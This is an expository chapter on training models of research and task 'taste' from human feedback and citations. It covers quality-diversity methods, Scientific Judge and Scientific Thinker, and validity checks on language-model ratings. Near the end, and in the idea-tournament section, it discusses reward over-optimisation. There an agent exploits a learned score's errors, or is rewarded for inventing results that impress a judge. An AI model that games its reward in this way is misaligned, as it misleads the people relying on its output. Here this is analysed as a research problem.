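People can also help an exploring agent without rating how interesting its behaviours are. In novelty search, the designer had to decide how to measure the distance between two behaviours, and a poor choice made the search much worse. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) learns this measure from people's judgements of how similar behaviours are.

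Their method builds on quality-diversity algorithms, which divide possible results into a grid and keep the best result found for each cell. A designer normally chooses the axes of the grid. Ding and colleagues instead show a judge three results and ask which of the last two is more like the first. If the answer is the second result, training reduces

loss = max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

where D is the distance between two results on the learned map and m is a safety margin. Suppose a judge considers slicing a potato more like slicing a carrot than like moving a fork. If the map puts the carrot at a distance of 3 and the fork at 1, with a margin of 1, the loss is 3. Once training has swapped the distances, the loss is 0.

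The program repeats this as the search proceeds, because its first results are random and often poor, and the differences between them may have little bearing on later ones. Ding and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had to reach many positions and on a robot in a maze. The score, out of 100, combines the quality of the results with the share of the grid they fill.

| How the program learned what counts as different | Arm | Maze |
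|---|---|---|
| Best automatic method, no feedback | 53.0 | 40.0 |
| Feedback collected once, at the start | 54.5 | 35.6 |
| Feedback collected throughout | 72.5 | 42.0 |
| The designer's own measure | 74.8 | 42.7 |

Collecting feedback throughout made a large difference for the arm and a smaller one in the maze. A program, not a person, gave all of this feedback, answering the questions from the true positions of the arm and the robot. These experiments therefore show that the method can recover a known measure from consistent answers, but human answers would be less consistent.

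A third experiment, on computer-generated pictures, took the answers from a model that other researchers had trained on human judgements. Fifty people compared the results with pictures from an ordinary image generator. They preferred the experiment's more varied set 58.4% of the time and the ordinary set 31.9%, and were undecided in the remaining cases. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method and also reports results that people would regard as more diverse.

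A household robot could use human judgements of similarity to avoid getting stuck rearranging the cutlery drawer. Most people would judge all 40,320 arrangements to be much alike, so the arrangements would fill only a few cells of the grid and leave the rest for other tasks. But putting the cutlery in the toaster would get its own cell, because people would judge it to be different. The builder still needs another judgement to show whether a task is worth doing.

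### Citations as a very large vote

Builders who want 700,000 answers can't get them by questioning a family, so they look for choices that people have already made. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measure impact by the number of citations a paper is expected to receive over all future years.

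They began with 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They treated the more cited paper in each pair as the preferred one. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This rule allows a pair with 10 and 2 citations but excludes one with 100 and 75, where the difference is only 25% of the higher count. They were left with 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

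The resulting model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing and then answers "A" or "B". During training it makes eight attempts at each pair. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the program then compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

If six of the eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes reasoning like that of the correct attempts more likely. If all eight are correct, the model learns nothing from the pair. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, Scientific Judge doesn't give each paper its own score, so it could reproduce a cycle like the one in the museum.

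Language models often favour whichever option comes first. Tong and colleagues therefore test each pair twice, swapping the order of the papers the second time, and count the pair as correct only if the model picks the more cited paper both times. A model that always picks the first paper is right only once per pair, so it scores zero. A model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

The table shows the results for their largest Qwen3 model, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, before and after training.

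| Test | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without any special training. The 1.1-point difference between it and Scientific Judge is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, and Scientific Judge did better in mathematics and physics. The training therefore brought a much smaller model up to the level of a leading one. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added data or used larger models.

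The strict scoring makes the gain from 69.7% to 82.7% hard to interpret. The untrained model failed on 30.3% of pairs, but it may have answered many of them correctly in one order. If it did so on all of them, it was right in 84.9% of individual readings. Some of the improvement could therefore come from giving the same answer in both orders, and the scores alone don't show how much. The problem is clearer with the smallest model in the study, which scored 5.3% before training. That is far worse than random guessing, so the model must usually have chosen by position.

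Tong and colleagues tried to rule out simple explanations for the model's improvement. The 2025 papers appeared after the period covered by the training pairs. The untrained model came out in July 2025 and could have seen some of them, but training also raised its score from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from September to December. A version trained only on computer science still improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%. The researchers also compared papers by the same computer scientist from the same three months, and papers with very similar topics. Training raised the model's score by 8.3 to 11.8 points in these tests, so fame and fashionable topics can't explain everything it learned.

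### A joint verdict or a popularity contest

Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They argue that in science this verdict shows up in citations. The argument has some merit, because people who cite papers in group theory mostly work on group theory, so they have the practice and the basis for comparison that Hume wanted in a judge. A paper that people still cite after thirty years has also passed something like his test of time.

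But nobody checks whether these judges are free from prejudice, and a citation isn't always a judgment of merit. A researcher may cite a data set because they used it, a rival's paper because reviewers expect it, or a fashionable paper because everyone else does. Researchers also see what others have cited, so their choices aren't independent. In one example that Tong and colleagues publish, Scientific Judge takes "citation momentum" into account and correctly predicts which of two papers is cited more. It makes sense to use momentum to predict citations, but momentum is no reason to think the paper deserves them.

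The 2025 papers are too recent for a test of time, since their citation counts date from July 2026, at most about nineteen months after publication. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers with high potential attract few citations at first, and that their controls cannot remove every bias.

The objection that citations measure usefulness is weaker than the objection that they measure popularity, because a useful question can be worth exploring even if it is dull. Still, a result can be useful later without seeming interesting now, or the reverse. Gangloff found that in Mathlib, later use did not help predict which theorems contributors had marked as main results. A model that learned from citations may overvalue convenient tools and undervalue beautiful results that nobody builds on.

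The best evidence that Scientific Judge learned more than popularity is its success at predicting which of two papers reviewers scored higher, since reviewers are supposed to assess quality. However, the test used only papers near the top and bottom of the ratings, and left out those on which reviewers disagreed most. The two papers' scores typically differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, a wider gap than in most real choices between research ideas.

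The result for online attention points in the other direction. Training on citations also improved predictions of this score, which, as Tong and colleagues say, measures attention and not scientific quality. Scientific Judge may have learned to recognise merit that all three audiences notice, or a broad appeal that helps a paper with all three. None of these tests can separate the two.

### The idea tournament

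Tong and colleagues then used a small version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and writes eight possible follow-ups, each with its own title and abstract. Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and

reward = comparisons won ÷ 7

An idea that beats five of its seven rivals earns a reward of 0.71. This turns pairwise choices into a reward without the Bradley–Terry formula. But the reward depends on the rivals, so a mediocre idea can earn a high one if the other seven are worse.

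After training on 4,000 papers, the larger version of Scientific Thinker won 81.5% of its contests against the same model before training. For papers from after the training period, it won 83.0%. It also won an average of 54.2% of contests against three leading language models, up from 30.3% before training. It usually beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but usually lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

The same three language models judged all of these contests by majority vote, using only titles and abstracts. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The models were prompted to predict which of the two papers would have more citations, so an 81.5% win rate means that they usually predicted more citations for the new ideas.

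Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. That accuracy may not carry over to invented papers. A real paper's abstract describes completed work, while Scientific Thinker can invent whatever result would impress a judge, and its training rewards it for doing so.

The researchers also trained a version of Scientific Thinker with an ordinary language model in place of Scientific Judge. It won 73.0% of its contests, so 23 of the 31.5 points by which the full system beat an even contest did not require training on citations. Learning from citations probably helped, but training with an ordinary language model already worked fairly well by this measure.

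### One researcher at a time

A citation count pools the judgments of thousands of researchers, so it hides disagreement, just as the vote on bread and radios does. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) tried to learn what a single researcher prefers. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of research proposals. The system learned from 15 of each person's choices and was tested on predicting the other 10.

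With so few choices, the system can't learn a person's taste from nothing. It first has a language model rate each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These ratings are the same for everyone. What differs between researchers is how much each criterion counts:

preference for A over B = sum of (weight × difference in rating) + adjustments from rules

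Suppose proposal A rates 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, while B rates 1 and 3. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.8 and generality 0.3 prefers A, because the difference between A's score and B's is 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.0. With the weights swapped, the difference is −1.0, and the researcher prefers B. The rules cover preferences that depend on context, which fixed weights can't express.

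The weights start from a population model meant to capture what researchers in general prefer. Its labels come from three language models that were shown how each project turned out, including its later citations. The population is therefore largely simulated, although the model did well at predicting real people. During training, a "teacher" model also uses these outcomes, the "privileged hindsight" of the title, to work out why the system misjudged a proposal and then rewrites the system's instructions. The new instructions may not reveal any outcome, and the system keeps them only if they improve its predictions on other proposals.

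With no information about the seven researchers, the population model scored 0.680 on their choices. An answer counts as right only if it is right in both orders of showing the two options, and choices the researcher felt sure about count for more. Adjusting the weights for each person gave 0.679, and adding personal rules raised the score to 0.693. Personalisation therefore added 0.013, or about one of the 70 test comparisons.

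Other methods did worse, with the best rival scoring 0.642 and GPT-5.5 scoring 0.479 when prompted with a researcher's 15 choices. The comparison with prompting slightly favors the formula, because the formula gives the same answer whichever order the proposals appear in. It would score about 0.5 by guessing at random, while a prompted model that guessed separately for each order would score 0.25.

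Personal choices helped more when the starting point was worse. With a weaker language model, the score rose from 0.538 to 0.648 after 13 choices, then fell to 0.613 after all 15. Even its best score was below the 0.680 that the stronger system achieved without any data on the individuals. Fan and colleagues also tried Scientific Judge, which was trained on citations, as the population model. It scored 0.644 after the same personal training, which made it a usable guide to these seven people's taste but not the best one available.

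An average over all pairs hides where personalisation matters. Fan and colleagues describe two researchers who judged the same ten pairs and disagreed on five. The population model gives everyone the same answer, so it could not be right about both researchers on any of those five. Personal weights predicted both choices correctly on one of them, and adding rules raised this to three. Correct predictions rose from 4 to 8 out of 10 for one researcher but fell from 7 to 6 for the other. This is one chosen example, so it shows that opposite tastes can be learned from 15 choices, but not that they usually will be.

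Twenty researchers, from fields including medicine and statistics, then used the system to look for research directions. The screen mixed its suggestions with those of GPT-5.5, which had read the same record of each person's earlier activity, and nobody knew which system had made which suggestion. When the two systems disagreed and the researcher engaged more with one suggestion, it was the personalised system's 68.4% of the time. The result supports this way of using a person's choices over putting them in a prompt, but it doesn't show how much the personalisation contributed, because the trial did not include the population model.

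A builder who can get only fifteen choices from each family member should therefore improve the general model first, then use the fifteen questions mainly for pairs people disagree about, such as bread and the radio, because everyone's answer about the forks is already known.

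## Testing a model of taste without an answer key

The builder should also hold out some of each person's choices for testing, since repeating answers from the training data proves nothing. Even a perfect score on the held-out choices would show only that the model can predict which of two tasks this family picks when asked. It might have learned to pick tasks that are hard or that sound impressive, and either rule could match the family's choices on ordinary test pairs.

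Psychologists have long had this difficulty with qualities such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers should judge a test of such a quality by checking predictions that follow from what it is supposed to measure. For example, scores on an anxiety questionnaire should rise before an exam and depend little on reading ability. A failed prediction doesn't by itself show whether the questionnaire, the theory of anxiety or the experiment was at fault. But a questionnaire that has passed many checks that it could have failed deserves more trust than one that has passed a single check very well.

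OMNI's near-tie with its researchers' own oracle was a weak check in this sense, because the prompt had largely given away the rule. A builder can run seven better ones, starting with the cheapest:

| Check | What it should catch |
|---|---|
| Do people agree with one another? | A question so vague that people answer at random |
| Does the model match their average? | A model that scores fork-moving above cooking |
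| Does it match their spread? | A model that gives a lukewarm score to tasks people love or hate |
| Does it match their reasons? | A model that scores tasks by difficulty |
| Can it judge what machines invent? | A model that can rank only recipes from cookbooks |
| Does it predict later choices? | A model of what people say, not what they do |
| Do its favourites turn out well? | A model that falls for a good description |

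If a worthless model had a 50% chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, it would have a 1 in 128 chance of passing all seven. In practice the checks are not fully independent. Raters who judge a task by its description will favour a model that also judges by description, and this can affect several of the checks, so the builder should change the raters and the material from one check to the next.

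### How well people predict one another

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, ran several of these checks on 12 language models, using competition mathematics. They recruited 63 crowdworkers who had taken mathematics at college and asked each to think about ten problems for at least a minute apiece, then rate them from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty. The full set of 18 problems included eight from American school competitions, eight altered versions of those, and two controls that everyone saw. The dull control was "What is 28 + 13?", and the researchers excluded anyone who rated its interest above 90. This rule removes careless raters, but it also lets the researchers' own taste determine whose ratings are included, so a high cutoff was sensible.

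The researchers then repeatedly split each problem's raters into two random halves and compared the halves' average ratings. The squared correlation (R²) between the halves was 0.72, meaning that one half's averages could account for 72% of the variation in the other's. They treat this as the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how unreliable the ratings are.

The best language model scored 0.78 against the crowdworkers' averages, higher than the 0.72 agreement between the two halves of the crowd. But 0.72 is too low to be a ceiling for the model, because smaller groups have noisier averages. Each half had only about 15 people per problem, while the model was compared with averages from about 31. The paper's appendix describes the splitting but mentions no correction for this difference in group size.

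The usual correction is the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliable the whole group is from the correlation between its halves:

correlation between halves = √0.72 ≈ 0.849

reliability of the whole group = 2 × 0.849 ÷ (1 + 0.849) ≈ 0.918

A correlation of 0.849 means real differences between problems make up 84.9% of the variance in a half-group's averages, and noise makes up the other 15.1%. Doubling the group halves the noise variance to 7.55, so real differences' share of the variance rises to 84.9 ÷ (84.9 + 7.55), which is again 0.918.

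That number is also the ceiling for R². When the researchers compared two halves, both were noisy, but a perfect model would have no noise of its own, so only the noise in the crowd's averages would lower its score. The ceiling is therefore about 0.92, well above the best model's 0.78. The researchers give a range of 0.53 to 0.87 for the split-half figure, which puts the corrected ceiling between 0.84 and 0.97.

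Votes between pairs also limit how high a model can score. If each worker has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular of two photographs, which fits the agreement that Abdullahu and Grabner measured, a majority of five workers will choose it only 84% of the time. A model that always named the more popular photograph would then seem wrong on 16% of pairs. GPT-4o matched the majority on 66% of pairs, well below the 84% limit.

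A high ceiling shows that people would give similar ratings again, but they could still be rating something other than how interesting a problem is, such as how clever it looks. Like other measures of agreement, the ceiling rises if the test includes absurd problems that everybody marks down.

### Matching the average

Across the 12 models, R² with the crowdworkers' averages ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. The best matches came from Mistral's models, most of which were poor at predicting how difficult people would find the same problems.

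Eighteen problems are too few to rank 12 models. By the standard formula, a measured R² of 0.78 on 18 problems is compatible with a true value from 0.50 to 0.91, and a measured R² of 0.48 is compatible with a true value from 0.11 to 0.77. The ranges should be wider still if an altered problem and its original tend to get similar ratings, because the set then contains fewer than 18 independent data points.

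Including the sum 28 + 13 may also have raised every model's R². Suppose a model has an R² of 0.30 on 17 problems, and the crowd's scores and the model's scores both have a standard deviation of 10 points. If we add one problem that both place 40 points below the average of the rest, R² rises to 0.58, although the model is no better at telling the other 17 apart. A builder should report the result with and without the obvious cases. For an agent that has already learned to avoid silly tasks, only the result without them matters.

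Correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores are too high or too low overall. A model that rated every task 20 points too high would still have an R² of 1. But a robot told to try anything scoring above 50 would try many tasks that the family had rated in the thirties.

Unlike the mathematics study, the image study compares its model with simpler predictors. The table gives the share of pairs on which each predictor picked the same picture as people did. The photograph results cover only pairs on which at least four of the five workers agreed. The second column comes from a test on frames from film trailers, in the Abdullahu and Grabner supplement.

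| Predictor | Everyday photographs | Film frames |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 60.1% |
| Earlier model trained on Flickr favourites | 69.6% | 44.6% |
| Model of visual beauty | 68.3% | 59.8% |
| Number of comments on Flickr | 68.0% | not applicable |
| Similarity to written descriptions of interesting pictures | 60.3% | 37.6% |
| Model of how memorable a picture is | 35.5% | 54.3% |

On photographs, GPT-4o beat guessing by 24 points but a simple count of comments by only about six, which is still a useful margin. On film frames, it did no better than the model of beauty. The predictor based on written descriptions did worst there, partly because it often rated completely black frames as interesting. Its descriptions included a cat in a tiny astronaut helmet, but none covered anything like a black screen. The frames were hard for every method, and even a model trained on people's own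 choices scored only 59.3%.

GPT-4o's score also leaves out the 36% of pairs on which it chose whichever photograph came second. On the remaining pairs, including those on which the workers disagreed, it matched the majority 66.2% of the time. Counting each excluded pair as a coin flip lowers that to about 60%, which is closer to what an agent would get if it asked GPT-4o about each pair only once.

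### Matching the spread

Suppose half of a group rates a problem 0 and the other half 100. A model that always answers 50 matches the group's average exactly but is off by 50 points for every member. An agent using that model would treat the problem as mildly interesting to everyone and probably never offer it to the people who would love it.

Mishra and colleagues measured this kind of failure with the Wasserstein distance. When both sides have the same number of ratings, you can calculate it by sorting each list from lowest to highest, pairing the ratings in order, and averaging the gaps.

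| Ratings, sorted | Gaps from people's ratings | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| People: 0, 0, 100, 100 | | |
| Model A: 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 |
| Model B: 0, 50, 50, 100 | 0, 50, 50, 0 | 25 |
| Model C: 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

All three models have the right average. In the study, two random halves of the crowdworkers were 9.5 points apart. The models were farther from the crowd, ranging from 12.4 points for the small Mistral 7B to 21.9 for OpenAI's o3, which is far better at mathematics.

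Mistral 7B's success depended on temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Its distance was 12.4 at a temperature of 1.0 but 19.0 at 0.3, about the same as several other models. The variation in its ratings could therefore be partly noise that happens to be as wide as the range of human opinion. Ratings drawn at random from a suitable distribution could match that spread too.

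Combining models worked better. The researchers tried all 4,083 possible pools, and the best one, three Mistral models and o3, had a distance of 9.07. With so many pools, one was likely to do well by luck, so they also chose pools using some of the problems and tested them on the others. The distance was still 9.13. This suggests the result wasn't just luck, though the evidence is weaker if some of the problems used to choose a pool had altered versions among those used to test it.

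The human figure of 9.5 is too lenient a benchmark for the pool's distance of 9.07, because it has the same flaw as the noise ceiling. It compares two half-groups of about 15 people, which will differ by chance even if they share exactly the same range of tastes. Chance differences shrink as groups grow, and the pool's distance compares about 30 of its ratings with about 31 from people, so a perfect pool should have scored about 7. Pooling helped a great deal, but the models' ratings could still be distinguished from the crowd's.

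A perfect match also wouldn't show who likes what. Builders sometimes hope to solve this by telling the model whom to imitate. Abdullahu and Grabner instructed GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, in one of two age groups. The model followed stereotypes when they showed it a blue car and a pink flower, but all eight characters agreed on all 116 pairs of everyday photographs in the final comparison.

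That result is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers kept only those of the 500 original pairs on which the order of the pictures never changed the answer. GPT-4o's preference was firmest on those pairs, so they were the least likely to show a difference. Real people from the eight groups might also have agreed, but nobody asked them. Still, GPT-4o's answers were far more uniform than people's. It gave the same answer in at least four of five runs on 95.5% of pairs, while at least four of five workers agreed on little more than half.

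### Matching the reasons

A model can make the same choices as people for different reasons, and its choices will differ from theirs when those reasons conflict. In mathematics, the most obvious possibility is that the model is judging difficulty rather than interest. Mishra and colleagues found that o3's ratings of interest and difficulty had an R² of 0.96 with each other, so they were almost the same rating. For the crowdworkers, the average R² was 0.47. Some of that gap may be noise, since one person's ratings of ten problems are less consistent than a model's ratings averaged over many answers. Still, an agent guided by o3's ratings would tend to look for harder problems, and could easily end up with long, tedious calculations.

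The researchers also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad to rate how important each of 11 qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, was to making a problem interesting. The four-point scale ran from "not important" to "very important", and the contestants' answers covered all of it. Most of the language models, asked 50 times each, used only one or two of the levels for each quality. Only two of the Mistral models spread their answers roughly as the contestants did.

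This compares what people and models claim to value in general, and people are often wrong about what they value. When the contestants explained their ratings of particular problems, their most common reasons were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated theorems, and an elegant solution. These may well have been their real reasons, but a survey can't prove it. Workers in the image study also had to explain their verdicts on single photographs, and Abdullahu and Grabner conclude that "a story was made up to support the decision". For pairs of photographs, many of the workers' reasons were too short to analyse, such as "nice". GPT-4o gave longer reasons, which often differed from the workers'. In one pair, it chose a metal sculpture of an insect for its craftsmanship, while all five workers preferred a bird, one of them because "this bird is cute".

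Changing one feature of a problem at a time is a better test than asking why it is interesting. For example, one competition problem in the study, 9901 × 101 − 99 × 10101, was changed to 999001 × 1001 − 999 × 1001001. Both answers are 2 and can be found with the same trick, so someone who cares about the trick should find the problems about equally interesting. Someone who dreads multiplying large numbers should like the second one less. If the model's ratings rise with the larger numbers and people's ratings don't change, the model is responding to something that people are not. A builder would need dozens of such pairs, because eight are too few to separate the effect of size from the peculiarities of each problem.

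Another shortcut is to measure how long a model reasons. The four reasoning models in the study spent longer on competition problems that they later rated as interesting. This pattern disappeared on olympiad problems, perhaps because understanding those takes so much of the effort.

### Judging what machines invent

An exploring agent will mostly face tasks it made up itself, so a model of taste that works only on human-made tasks is of little use to it. Mishra and colleagues had three language models write competition problems, removed the invalid ones by hand, and asked 30 new crowdworkers to rate a selection without telling them where the problems came from. The crowdworkers liked the problems reasonably well, with average ratings for the three models between 59 and 63 out of 100 and no significant difference between them.

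The 12 models then predicted those ratings, and the best reached a correlation of only 0.34. The earlier figures were squared correlations (R²). Squared, this one is 0.11, so the best model accounted for about a ninth of the variation in the ratings. On the human-written problems, the unsquared correlations were between 0.69 and 0.88, but the models that did well there did no better than the others here.

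The evidence is weak, since a correlation of 0.34 on about two dozen problems is compatible with anything from about −0.1 to 0.7. The machine-written problems may also have varied less in quality, which would lower any correlation. But the models' judgement could plausibly fail on these problems, because they formed a separate cluster when the researchers mapped all the problems by similarity. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) similarly compares the whole range of research ideas that language models produce with the range found in human papers.

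The raters may be partly at fault. One invented problem defines d and i through equations and asks for the remainder when d is divided by i, but d works out to 11.4, so the question has no ordinary answer. It got past the check for invalid problems and received an average rating of 75.3, the second highest in its batch. Another problem builds a sequence in which every two neighbours add up to a perfect square. The first five terms are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, which are the triangular numbers, and many mathematicians would enjoy discovering that. Its average rating was 53.3, third from the bottom.

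The raters only had to think about each problem for a minute, so many presumably never reached the surprise in one or the mistake in the other. A model that failed to predict their ratings might have had better taste than they did. To find out, the builder would have to ask people to rate the problems again after solving them.

### Predicting what people do later

Choices that require people to give something up, even just an afternoon, are better evidence of interest than clicks on a form. A family may tell the builder that bread is more interesting than the radio, then spend Saturday working on the radio. The builder can seal the model's predictions of such choices, wait a month and count how many came true. Scientific Judge passed a related test when it picked out the more cited of two papers published after its training data ended, although citations come from a whole profession rather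 than from one person.

The family also has to make enough choices. If a model is right about 60% of the time, the builder needs roughly 200 choices between two options to have a good chance of showing that it does better than chance. Seven free afternoons provide too few, so the builder can gather smaller decisions, such as which of the robot's reports people open and which tasks they ask to see again.

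Seeing the model's suggestions can change what people choose. If the robot offers bread every morning, the family will bake more bread, and the prediction will come true even if it was a bad one. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether the problems that models recommend will influence how people judge problems afterwards. In mathematics, the influence could be large. Braverman complains that people ask what will happen to mathematics, as though mathematicians were spectators, when they could be deciding what they want to happen. Publishing a model's forecasts of their choices could turn them into spectators. The simplest protection is to withhold the suggestions from some people and test the predictions on them.

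Even a perfect forecast of what people will choose doesn't show whether they will be glad they chose it. Someone may consistently pick problems with striking titles and then regret it within days.

### Carrying the ideas out

The check that takes the most work is to carry out an idea and then ask people to judge the result. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with research ideas about prompting language models. An earlier study had collected ideas from human experts and from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and reviewers had found the AI's ideas better. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each a randomly chosen idea from a topic they preferred, without revealing its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details, such as the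 data set, but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

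On excitement, the measure closest to interest, the AI's ideas scored 1.25 points higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them and 0.59 points lower afterwards. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. It is less certain that the AI's ideas ended up worse, because with only 43 projects the final differences could be chance. Those differences are significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but that overstates the evidence because four or five reviewers judged each project.

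Poor workmanship doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly equal marks for following the original idea and identical marks for code quality, though people spent about 19 fewer hours on the AI's ideas. Six of the AI's proposals had included studies with human participants, which had excited reviewers, but the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six proposals did not change the conclusion.

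The better explanation is that the early reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work. Several wrote that an idea would be exciting if it did. Once there were results, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had never been tested against a strong competitor. Early scores were mostly poor predictors of later ones, and among the AI's ideas, those rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting later. A model of taste trained on the early scores would have learned to favor ideas that sounded promising. Tong and colleagues' idea tournament had no protection against this, since its judges saw only titles and abstracts.

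Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and today's systems may well propose ideas that hold up when people try them. The lesson about testing still applies, because the gap appeared in the judgements of human experts. To test a model of taste, researchers could have people carry out some ideas the model ranked high, some it ranked low and some chosen at random, without anyone knowing which is which.

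Such a test is slow and costly. At the rates Si and colleagues give, their 43 projects and the reviews cost about $123,000, excluding computing. They suggest training models to predict how ideas will turn out, which would be much cheaper, but those predictions would also need validating. Three months may also be too short. An idea can fail as a project and still lead someone to a better one, as the crescents and doughnuts on Picbreeder led to the Skull, and reviewers who score a four-page paper will usually miss that.

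### Demonstrations of research taste

An essay from October 2026 predicts that AI laboratories will soon try to show that their systems have "research taste" in mathematics. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, the essay predicts that OpenAI will run an internal model called Bel on a single problem from one mathematician's area, then say that Bel can find and exhaust all the related problems in that person's research programme.

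A demonstration like that would show remarkable ability but give little evidence of taste. A mathematician would have supplied the starting problem, and so would already have judged that the area deserved attention. A system that works through every related problem also doesn't have to choose among them, just as a robot that lays the cutlery in all 40,320 orders doesn't have to judge which orders are interesting.

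The claim also depends on who decides which problems are related, and when. If someone draws up the list after Bel has finished, Bel can hardly fail. Suppose the mathematician writes down the 20 questions she most wants to pursue and keeps the list secret. If Bel may propose 2,000 problems, it could include all 20 and still be wrong 99% of the time. If it may propose only 20 and eight of them are on her list, that would be impressive, provided she hadn't mentioned those eight in talks or papers in Bel's training data.

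Matching her list would show that Bel can predict her taste. It would give Bel no credit for a question she would have loved but had never thought of. To test for such questions, she could rank Bel's proposals blind, mixed with some from colleagues who know the area and some routine variations that are true and new but dull. A year later, she could report which ones she had worked on, and other mathematicians could judge the results.

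Outsiders would need the full record to check any of this, including the prompts and the problems that Bel considered and dropped. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes how the company consulted an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about its October release, and promises better citations and clearer writing in future releases. Those changes will make the proofs easier to read, but Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. They also note that the model solved about 9% of the problems in this release, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. Without knowing who picked the problems and how, a reader can't tell how much of that difference comes from the model and how much from the choice of problems.

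## Keeping the model valid while an agent optimises against it

A model of taste can pass all seven checks and still fail once an agent uses it. The builder chose the tasks for the checks, but the agent searches for whatever scores highest, which leads it to the model's mistakes. Goodhart's law describes this problem and is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In machine learning, the result is called over-optimisation, where the agent keeps raising the score after the quality it was meant to measure has stopped improving.

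### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a family's true interest in possible tasks averages 0, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The model's score for each task is the true value plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 10. The scores then have a correlation of 0.71 with the true values, which most builders would welcome. The robot considers n tasks and performs the one with the highest score.

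If values and errors both follow a bell curve, the winner's true value is on average

true value = score × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

which here is score × 100 ÷ 200, or half the score.

| Tasks considered | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Gap | True value if one task in 1,000 is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.3 |
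| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 22.9 | −23.2 |
| 10,000 | 54.5 | 27.2 | 27.2 | −50.0 |

The gap between the top task's score and its true value grows with the number of tasks searched, because the task that scores highest among many is usually both good and overrated by chance. Its true value still rises, however, so if random error were the only problem, a longer search would always help a little.

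The last column adds a worse kind of error. One task in 1,000 is now a trap, like putting the cutlery in the toaster, which the model scores at 100 points but the family would value at −50. A robot that considers ten tasks has a 1% chance of meeting a trap, and one that considers 1,000 has a 63% chance. The robot chooses a trap whenever it meets one, so the family does best if it considers only about 45 tasks. A test on 300 random tasks would have had a 74% chance of containing no trap, so the builder could easily have approved this model.

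Mistakenly high scores tend to occur on kinds of tasks where nobody has checked the model. For example, if recipes with more ingredients were more interesting in all the family's examples, the model gives its top score to a stew with ninety ingredients. The model may also have learned a coincidental pattern, such as cooks writing longer descriptions of tasks they enjoy. A longer description of swapping forks could then raise the task's score without making it more interesting.

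### Measuring the damage

It is expensive to have people judge an agent's output at every stage of a search. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large preference model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller preference models on its choices, selected the answers that the smaller models scored highest, and checked those answers with the large one. The true score rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, it followed

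true score = d × (α − β × d)

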